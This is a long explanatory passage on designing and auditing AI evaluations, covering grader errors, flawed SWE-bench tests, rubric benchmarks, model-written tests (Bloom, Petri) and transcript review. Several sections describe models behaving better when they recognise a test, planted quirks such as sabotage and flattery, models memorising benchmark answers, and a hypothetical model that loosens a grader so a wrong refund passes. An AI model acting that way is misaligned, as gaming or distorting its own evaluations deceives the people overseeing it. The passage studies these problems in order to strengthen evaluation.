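It also matters which way a grader errs. In this invented example, model A truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and model B on 70%. The grader rejects 20% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones, so it reports:

- A: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 52%
- B: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 59%

The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7. Whenever the error rates are the same for both models, the gap is multiplied by a constant, here 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70. Anyone who knows the error rates can recover the true scores. For A, (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 gives the true 60%.

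Now suppose the grader handles B's writing style badly and rejects 30% of B's good answers. B's score becomes 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 52%, the same as A's. Adding items won't help, because it will only make both 52% estimates more precise.

To find the problem, people have to check the grader on each model separately, using a large sample of answers. Among 50 good answers from each model, the grader would wrongly reject about 10 of A's and 15 of B's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 300 from each, it would reject about 60 and 90, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. A statistician can notice the difference, but only someone who knows the subject can read B's rejected answers and see that they are correct.

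### Criteria that change during grading

In the examples so far, we have assumed that people know what they want the grader to do. Shankar and colleagues asked their nine participants to use a tool to grade a model that had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria, wrote several graders for each one, and kept the graders that best matched the participant's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

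Participants kept changing their minds as they graded. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of them also mentioned twice giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

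Participants also meant different things by the same words. They all wanted a rule against hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second.

Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade, but they discover their criteria by grading. One participant who had started by choosing criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the finished graders matched their own grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6, averaging just below 4.

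This was a small study of volunteers who could all code. They had up to 40 minutes, and most worked on a task they hadn't chosen. The study shows that criteria change, but not that the later ones are better. The two who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

The finding matters whenever one team writes a specification and another builds the grader. If the shop's designer writes a rubric for tone before she has graded any replies, she is probably sending the engineers a first draft. She should grade a few dozen replies first, then give the engineers the rubric with her grades, including the borderline cases and her reasons. The engineers also need to be able to ask her about replies the rubric doesn't cover. If she then changes a criterion, somebody has to regrade the old replies, or the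 new scores won't be comparable with the earlier ones.

If the designer has read only model A's replies, she may have fitted the rubric to A's habits, and model B could lose marks for differences she never thought about. Before comparing the two, she should develop the rubric on a mixture of their replies without knowing which model wrote which, then freeze it before anyone adds up the scores.

### Tests borrowed from software projects

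Programming seems to offer a way around these difficulties, because software projects already have automatic tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses such tests to grade models. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that developers had resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is given the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code without access to the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The changed code has to pass all of them.

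The people who wrote these tests knew the code well, but they were checking one particular fix, usually their own, and had no reason to allow for a different one. Many issue descriptions were also too vague to show which of several reasonable fixes would pass the tests.

OpenAI therefore had 93 developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 problems, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Three developers reviewed each problem independently, and OpenAI kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which it published in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them using an open-source agent framework that had scored 16% on the original benchmark. Some of that rise came from removing unfair problems, but the screening may also have removed some that were merely hard. Developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes to fix and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

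By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of the problems, and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark was at fault. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A further team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

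- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, and required details that a correct solution could do without;
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and checked for things the description never asked for;
- 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem with narrow tests, they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another problem, the tests are too wide because they cover three bugs that the original developer fixed at once, while the description covers only one.

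The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share of faulty problems could be higher, because the engineers didn't examine the other 362. They examined problems that a strong model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct code. Tests that accept bad code are more likely to be in the problems that models pass.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name from a later version of the software. A model that had memorised the project's history could therefore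 beat a better programmer on a problem with a faulty grader.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five human engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation.

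The engineers were more likely than the agents to report tests that let incomplete solutions pass. They chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. SWE-Bench Pro had also used a program to collect its tasks from project histories. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Experienced developers also wrote the borrowed tests, so the important change is that the new authors would know they were writing tests for models.

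### What maintainers would merge

Even a fair test of whether code works doesn't show whether anyone would want to use it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the benchmark's results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

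The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. After this adjustment, models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

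Sometimes the maintainers' reason was that the code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In other cases, the code broke something else or didn't fix the problem, even though it had passed every test. The tests in these last cases were too lenient, a flaw that OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find.

The 68% rests on 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty. Repeating the adjustment with those values gives a gap of roughly 16 to 29 points, so the main result still holds. The study has other limits. Models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

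One of METR's smaller findings seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two organisations asked different questions. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one problem. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, and asked whether the tests could reject working code. METR asked whether maintainers would accept the code that the tests had rejected. Since the maintainers turned down so much code that passed the tests, they would presumably also turn down a lot of working code that failed them.

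### Graders written for models

Maintainers can also write the grader themselves, as they did for FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues built the first version at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, with more than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). It has 150 tasks, each of which took its author over 40 hours.

Maintainers write a rubric for each task and decide which criteria are *blockers*, meaning they would reject a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Code grades whatever it can, and a model judges qualities such as readability.

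Some graders combine a model with code. In one, the model first adapts the tests to the names the solution uses, so that a solution doesn't fail over the name of a function, and code then runs the tests. This would help with faults like the one involving `get_annotation`. Another grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the bug.

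One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the solution fails under the rubric because, if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. No test of the program's current behaviour would catch this, and only someone who expects to maintain the code is likely to object. Another maintainer might have accepted the code with a comment.

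Task authors also test their own graders. Each one tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one to check whether the rubric wrongly fails it. They write four more solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out. An experienced lead then reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but in one place the figure covers bad solutions that pass and in another it covers grading errors of both kinds. They don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project would agree with the rubric, which METR's 68% suggests would be well worth knowing.

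Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, with 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally accepted, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says that closer review often found cases that the original code had missed. So even code that experts had written and accepted often needed work before it could serve as a reference solution.

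Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the model should fix both. Such a criterion resembles the over-wide tests that OpenAI criticised, since the prompt doesn't mention the second bug. Cognition argues that a good programmer could infer the requirement from the instructions and the existing code. That seems fair for a second copy of the same bug, but not for two unrelated bugs fixed on the same day. Many cases will fall in between, and judging them takes someone who knows what contributors to that project normally do.

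The new version changed the ranking of the eight models that Cognition compared. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both versions, with 54.6% on the old one and 45.5% on the new. SWE-2, which Cognition trained itself, fell from third place (50.0%) to sixth (23.9%). Cognition had used the older version in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) to show how close its model was to the leaders. The fall suggests that Cognition didn't design the new rubrics to flatter its own model. It could also mean that SWE-2 was better suited to the older test than to programming in general.

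Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the rubrics hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

### Rubrics by physicians

HealthBench grades medical advice using rubrics written by physicians. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped to develop it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics cover seven themes and five aspects of a reply.

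It has many more items than FrontierCode, and it is harder to say who has the authority to decide what counts as a good answer. A maintainer can settle what her own project will accept, even if a colleague would have decided differently, but no physician can do that for medicine. Clinicians don't always agree on what would harm a patient, so other doctors need to check a rubric written by one, preferably including some who work in different health systems. A doctor in a city might reasonably send a patient to hospital for a scan, while one in a remote area might have to weigh the scan against a day's journey.

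The survey also reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but that performance was about a third lower in the worst cases. Models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information. An average can hide such failures, and so can a rubric that only adds up points. For example, a reply to someone with chest pain might be accurate, clear and kind but never mention calling an ambulance. If the rubric deducts one point out of ten for that omission, the reply still scores 90%. If the rubric treats the omission as a blocker, as FrontierCode does with serious faults in code, the reply scores zero. An engineer can add a blocker in minutes but needs a physician to decide which omissions should be blockers.

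## Using AI models to write evaluations

Each FrontierCode task took its author more than 40 hours. A language model could draft a hundred refund cases for the imaginary shop in minutes, with customers, order records and rubrics, but someone still has to check whether they are any good. That can take longer than writing a few by hand.

### From one sentence to a thousand items

The shop might go about it like this:

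1. A person states the behaviour to test, such as "the agent gives in when customers plead for a late refund", and perhaps adds an example or two.
2. A model drafts the scenarios and the rubric.
3. A second model removes duplicates, impossible cases and customers nobody would believe in.
4. People read a sample, correct the instructions and have the model draft again.
5. Once the sample looks right, the harness runs the full set.

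Reading a sample of the items will catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fifth of the items share a fault, someone who reads 20 of them will almost certainly come across it. If only 2% do, reading 50 items gives a 64% chance of finding at least one example, and a 95% chance requires reading about 150.

Models also tend to repeat patterns in the items they write, as the support agent did by putting every refused refund on day 45. A model that writes 1,000 items is still one author. If its items have the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier for human authors, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 1,000 items then give about as much precision as 20 independent ones, and a score of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. Splitting the work equally between three models would reduce the standard error to under 7 points. The real correlation could be higher or lower, but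 it is unlikely to be zero.

### Bloom and its planted quirks

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a written description of a behaviour into an evaluation. The researcher starts with a *seed*, a file that contains the description, any example transcripts, and settings such as which models to use. A model first expands the description, then drafts scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model being tested. Next, a model plays the user and any software tools, and tries to bring out the behaviour. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

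The team used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging users' delusions, and ran them on 16 models. Designing, refining and generating the tests took a few days. The main result for each model is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. This share is useful for comparing models under similar pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would meet the behaviour, because the simulated user keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns.

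Nobody knows how often a model is really sycophantic, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on versions of Claude they had instructed to show ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily peppier during a conversation. Bloom gave these versions clearly higher scores than ordinary Claude for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as much as the version told to do so.

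This is a good test of whether Bloom can find a behaviour that someone has described. But the researchers used the same description to plant each quirk and to seed Bloom, so the test can't show whether the description captured what they had in mind. If the shop's description of "giving in" left out store credit, Bloom could pass this kind of test and still miss every agent that hands out store credit.

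The team also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared its scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that Claude models made, which probably helped Claude's result.

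### L2-Bench and its editors

Bloom's users decide for themselves how much to read. In L2-Bench, a test of how well models support the teaching of English as a second language, experts step in at fixed points. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, describe a process modelled on publishing:

1. *Design:* teaching experts write example tasks by hand and prepare the prompts.
2. *Draft:* models write tasks, marking criteria and reference answers.
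3. *Review:* experts revise the drafts, and their changes can send an item back for redrafting.
4. *Approve:* a different expert checks that the item makes sense as teaching.
5. *Publish:* the team releases the items in numbered versions.

The models draft at most 144 items at a time, so the experts' corrections to one batch can improve the next. The team settled its general criteria before the models drafted any criteria for individual tasks, to limit the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues found. It also varied the tasks using 33 factors, including the learners' age, class size and internet access. This is a sensible precaution, because a model would otherwise keep writing tasks for the same kind of classroom.

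In March 2026, 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated 474 of the items. On a five-point scale, the tasks averaged 4.42 for authenticity and the criteria 4.18 for adequacy. Individual raters often disagreed, and they had no wholly human-written tasks for comparison. The ratings are decent evidence that teachers find the tasks acceptable, but they don't show whether experts working without AI would have written better ones.

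The practitioners also compared the reference answers with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, without knowing which was which. They preferred the reference answer 51.3% of the time, far below the team's target of 70%. They clearly preferred it only for tasks about learners' emotions, where they chose it 64% of the time, and with twelve areas to compare, even that result may be partly due to chance. The experts' revisions seem to have made little noticeable difference to other practitioners, perhaps because current models already answer such questions well. If so, experts' time might be better spent choosing the tasks and criteria than revising the answers.

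### Does the author's family have an advantage?

Two experiments by Gupta and colleagues show that the choice of authoring model matters. In one, which tested political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Letting the authoring model search the web also made the questions mostly neutral, while giving it politically charged examples produced charged questions on both sides.

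In the other experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote all the scenarios, but four models played the user. When Opus 4.1 also played the user, Claude with the planted pep scored about 6 points higher than ordinary Claude on the ten-point scale. When GPT-5 played the user, the difference was only about 1 point. A researcher who used GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk hardly existed.

Neither experiment tests whether models do better on tests that their own family wrote. Checking this would require models from two families to each write a test and then take both. Suppose, in an invented example, that model A scores 72% and model B scores 66% on the test A wrote. On the test B wrote, A scores 64% and B scores 70%. Each model is 6 points ahead on its own test, but they tie at 68% across both, so using only one test would make the model that wrote it look better.

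Using a model to write an evaluation could also put that model's family at a disadvantage. If the model drafts the items and the team keeps only those it fails, the finished test will be unusually hard for that model and perhaps for related models.

More is known about favouritism in grading. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models gave a transcript a higher score when told that Claude had written it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10, though the older Haiku 4.5 showed a larger bias. This is reassuring about one kind of bias in two models, but a grader may also favour a familiar style without being told who wrote the transcript.

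Claude Opus 4.7 came first on L2-Bench with 85.5%, ahead of GPT 5.4 with 84.1%. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and even a small bias towards a related model could matter when scores are this close. Edgell and colleagues limited the room for favouritism by having the grader check one criterion at a time against a reference answer. They leave a fuller audit to future work, and accept that systematic errors could explain gaps as small as those between the top models.

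### When the test looks like a test

The model being tested may also recognise a model-written scenario as a test and behave better than usual. Of the 16 models Gupta and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of this.

The problem also affects Petri, another open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri explores a model's behaviour more broadly, whereas Bloom measures one behaviour in depth. Anthropic automated this work because there were far more behaviours to check than researchers could test by hand. A person writes a short instruction for each scenario, an "auditor" model acts it out with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcript.

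Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make the scenarios more convincing. Researchers rewrote the instructions by hand because the auditor often filled gaps in them with implausible details. For example, they added specific names and places and removed phrases implying nobody was watching. They also had another model check each of the auditor's moves and send unrealistic ones back for rewriting before the tested model saw them.

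On Claude models, the rewritten instructions reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 22%, the automatic check by 37%, and both together by 47%, so people's edits still helped when a model was already filtering the scenarios. But the researchers could count only cases where a model stated that it was being tested, so they could not distinguish a model that noticed and said nothing from one that didn't notice.

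Making the tests more realistic also made some of them weaker. Researchers had moved the opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material, and some models missed them. A low score could then mean either that a model had noticed the opportunities and not taken them or that it had never noticed them, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out which.

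Anthropic has since released an add-on, Dish, that can run Petri's tests with the real instructions and software that surround a model in use. This should remove many artificial details, though a model can still recognize a scenario as a test if its premise is odd. Some tests need an odd premise, such as an assistant with access to secrets that no company would give it.

### Models as reviewers

The shop's workflow relies on a second model to throw out bad drafts. Some of the best evidence on whether this works comes from school exams. In *Automated item evaluation*, Maeda and Lu (2026) used 52,759 English and mathematics items from a large American testing programme, which had permanently rejected 34% of them. They trained one version of a classifier to predict the rejections from each item's text, and another that also used a short critique written by a language model.

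The main measure was the chance that the classifier would rate a random rejected item as worse than a random accepted one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It scored 76% from the text alone and 80% with the critiques. The model that wrote the critiques scored 50% when asked to accept or reject each item. That model was tiny by current standards, with 600 million parameters, and a large one would very probably do better. Still, the programme's record of past decisions was clearly valuable, so a company that rejects draft items should keep them and record why it rejected them.

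Such a filter is most useful when new drafts cost almost nothing, because it discards many good drafts along with the bad. At a strict setting, Maeda and Lu's classifier caught 90% of the rejected items but also flagged 58% of the good ones. If 340 of 1,000 drafts were bad, about 310 drafts would survive the filter, including 34 bad ones. The share of bad items would fall from 34% to 11%.

The classifier tended to flag harder items, so a similar filter could discard good, hard items and make an AI evaluation too easy. At its normal setting, the classifier also caught only 27% of the items that the programme had rejected over bias, fairness or accessibility. That figure is rough, because only about a fifth of the rejected items had a usable reason on record. Most of these items were in English, and the classifier wasn't given the reading passages that went with them. Until there is better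 evidence, people should check for bias, fairness and accessibility problems themselves.

The programme had rejected some items because of how students performed on them, so these results don't measure only agreement with human reviewers. When Tseng and colleagues compared older models directly with experts, the models often disagreed with the experts.

### Supervisors who don't write code

At Notion, model behavior engineers, who need no engineering background, supervise the agents that write evaluations. In Latent Space's interview, co-founder Simon Last says an agent should be able to download a dataset, run an evaluation, investigate a failure and fix it while a person oversees the whole process. Sarah Sachs says this process still takes a lot of supervision. The supervisors also sort through the failures and tell the company where to invest next. Last says the approach has worked extremely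 well, but gives no figures.

An agent with this much freedom can make a failure disappear by fixing the product or by weakening the test. A supervisor can tell which happened without reading code if the system shows her in plain language whether the product or the test changed. If the shop's agent used to fail a case for refunding $110 and now passes, she should ask whether the agent has stopped making that refund or the test no longer checks for it.

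Anthropic encourages salespeople and product managers to write test cases with a coding agent. They can submit these as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before accepting. But a salesperson will probably remember the times when the product did too little, because customers complain about those.

Anthropic had to avoid a similar imbalance when it tested web search in its Claude app, so the team included questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. When many people contribute cases, someone needs to look at the whole collection and fill the gaps.

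### A model that helps to test itself

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

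Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because that finding presumably relied in part on infrastructure that the model had helped to debug. The first doesn't depend on that infrastructure, but it is a judgement about training methods, and such judgements can change. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, saying that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

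A model can distort its own test without having hidden goals. Suppose a shop asks a model to find out why its refund agent fails two test items. In the first, the agent correctly refunds $60, but the database records "60" and the grader expects "60.00". In the second, the agent pays out $110 without permission. If the model changes the grader to check only that some refund went through, both items pass, though the second should still fail. An engineer with a launch the next morning may welcome that result. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but a model can make many more such changes in a day than a colleague can review.

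The most practical safeguard would be a set of old transcripts with grades that people have already checked, stored where the model can't edit them. The harness would grade them again after every change to the grader, and the $110 refund should still fail. This is similar to Bloom's planted quirks, except that the evaluation would be tested whenever somebody changes it. These transcripts wouldn't catch a change that affects only new kinds of cases, so a person who understands the grader should also approve each change.

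Using models from several developers helps too. For Petri 2.0's published comparison, Anthropic used one of its own models and one from OpenAI as auditors, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. If the judges disagree sharply about one company's model, people know which results to check. But models trained on similar data may miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent people.

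Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation organisation, so that others will see the results as neutral. The handover prevents Anthropic from quietly changing the public version to suit its models, but it doesn't affect how Anthropic sets up and runs the tool internally, where launch pressure is greatest.

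### The work left for people

People do some of the remaining work, such as making a scenario believable and perhaps checking items for unfairness, because models aren't yet good enough at it. Better models could take over much of this. Bloom also advises against using the tool to judge whether code works or a mathematical solution is correct, because the judge model may not be able to tell. That limit should matter less as models improve, and harnesses can often run the code instead.

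Other jobs should stay with people even if models become excellent writers. A model can list twenty meanings of "helpful", but the organisation has to choose one and take responsibility for the choice. When Petri's developers write seed instructions, they spend most of their time thinking up behaviours and situations worth testing. Bloom's users do their most hands-on work when they read early samples to check whether the test captures what they meant. Both tasks help establish what people want to know, and only those people can confirm that a draft tests for it.

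The shop's model would have a conflict of interest in approving its own test, however skilled it becomes, so it shouldn't have the final say on a change that turns its failures into passes. It could write all the refund cases and most of the grader, but the head of customer service would still decide whether a customer who pleads on day 31 deserves an exception, and a colleague would have to approve any change to the $100 check.

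## Reviewing an evaluation before relying on it

Suppose the shop now has 200 refund items, some written by support staff and some by a model, and its agent scores 60%. The agent may be bad at refunds, but some items may also be impossible or have wrong answer keys, and the grader may reject good answers. Someone has to check the test before the head of customer service acts on the score. It makes sense to start with checks that need no model and finish with those that need results from many models. The division of work below is a judgement.

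| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it can miss | Who it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert solves each item without seeing the key | Wrong keys, ambiguous instructions, missing information | Grader bugs, shortcuts that a person wouldn't try | A domain expert who didn't write the item |
| A reference solution goes through the grader | Broken graders, missing files, impossible items | Valid answers that differ from the reference | An evaluation specialist, with a solution from a domain expert |
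| Someone reads transcripts | Good answers that failed, bad answers that passed, cheating | Rare faults, if the sample is small | A model developer for the agent's behaviour, a domain expert for its answers |
| Someone computes item statistics | Items that strong models fail and weak ones pass | Faults that affect all models alike | An evaluation specialist, then a domain expert to judge the suspicious items |

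### Before any model takes the test

The second expert should get what the agent gets and nothing more. METR does something similar, mainly to measure how long its tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. This can also reveal faults in a task, such as a missing file that leaves a professional stuck.

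This check takes a lot of work when tasks are long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those.

Solving an item from its instructions can also show that the grader contradicts them. Anthropic reports that several METR tasks told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Claude lost marks for stopping at the target, and models that ignored the target scored higher. A human expert might well have stopped at the target too, which would have exposed the fault. A reference solution could easily have passed the grader without revealing it, because people who write one tend to aim for the best possible score.

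In its revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get the marks without doing the work. It also added 73 tasks. Its estimate of the length of task that GPT-5 can complete half the time rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, and the figures don't separate the effect of repairing tasks from the effect of adding them.

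The specialist should check that the reference solution passes and that an empty answer and a plausible wrong one fail. An empty answer would have exposed the fault in τ-bench's airline items. Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that solves the task automatically, which makes it easy to repeat the check in case the test breaks after release. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had stopped working properly because websites had changed. As a result, a leading open-source agent scored 28 percentage points too low on that section.

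### CORE-Bench, from 42% to 95%

Some faults appear only when someone reads what a good model did. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can take the code and data from a published paper, reproduce the results and answer questions about them. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then found faults in the test and ran the model with a less constrained *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. With the faults corrected and the new scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

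Anthropic's guide gives only the two scores, so a reader can't tell whether the lower one was due mainly to faults in the test or to the old scaffold. The benchmark's maintainers give more detail in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). Changing the scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78% before anyone corrected the grading. The maintainers then accepted eight answers after checking them by hand and removed one task, which raised the score to 95%.

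The scaffold added 36 points and the corrections 17, but these figures depend on the order of the changes. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, with 19 passes under the old scaffold and 35 under the new one. After the corrections, the model passed 42 of the remaining 44. Nobody seems to have regraded the old run. If it also contained good answers to all eight disputed tasks, correcting the test alone would have raised its score to 27 out of 44, or 61%. If it contained none, the score would have stayed near 43%. The scaffold's contribution on the corrected test could therefore be between about 34 and 52 points.

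The grading faults came from a reasonable procedure. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and used the variation between runs to decide how far an answer could differ from theirs. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader allowed no difference. In Anthropic's example, the grader expected 96.124991… and failed an answer of 96.12. Some instructions were also vague enough that a valid reading led to a failing grade. The task the maintainers removed relied on a dataset at a web address that no longer worked.

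When the maintainers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, and its faults were much less apparent. Stronger agents later found correct methods that the maintainers hadn't expected. Somebody should therefore read transcripts at launch and again whenever a much better model takes the test.

Corrections can also make a leaderboard harder to read. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* page, only the score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code includes manual checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold scored 62% from the automatic grader alone. Comparing that with Opus 4.5's manually checked 95% would exaggerate the difference between the two models, so the fair comparison is with its automatic score of 78%. A shared scaffold also doesn't suit all models equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the maintainers' scaffold and only 42% with Claude Code.

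### Faults that lower the score, and faults that raise it

Carlini was well placed to find these faults because a model developer knows what the model can usually do, can run it in several ways and will be suspicious when it fails something easy. He also worked for the company whose model gained 53 points. The faults were real, and the maintainers spent three days validating his results, but a developer has much less reason to look for bad answers that the evaluation passed.

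Reviewing only the failures can distort a score even when every correction is right. Suppose the shop's grader passes 120 of the 200 attempts, but ten of those passes are wrong and so are ten of the failures. The errors cancel out, so the score of 60% is correct. A developer who reads only the failures will find ten good answers and raise the score to 65%, which is five points too high.

The organization should have people read transcripts of both passes and failures, without telling them which model produced each one. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, covered only problems that its own model often failed.

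METR looks for undeserved passes. It runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, and uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks sometimes need repairs. METR's reviewers don't work for the company that made the model, so they lack the most obvious motive for reading only the failed runs.

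### Items that strong models fail

Reviewers cannot read every transcript from a large test, but item statistics help them decide which items to read first. The simplest is the *discrimination index*, which compares how strong and weak models do on one item. To calculate it, a reviewer ranks the models by their scores on the rest of the test, then subtracts the weakest group's pass rate on the item from the strongest group's.

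Suppose nine of the ten strongest models pass an item and four of the ten weakest do. The index is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, as expected for a sound item. If only three of the ten strongest pass and seven of the ten weakest do, the index is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which suggests that the answer key is wrong. The strong models may be answering correctly and being marked wrong, while the weak ones make the same mistake as the item's author.

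When stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones, that only suggests the item is faulty. If ten of 20 models pass an item and passing is unrelated to ability, there is about a 9% chance that three or fewer of the strongest ten pass. An item can also have a correct key and a wrong answer that capable models are especially likely to choose. The specialist can find the item, but a domain expert has to say what, if anything, is wrong with it.

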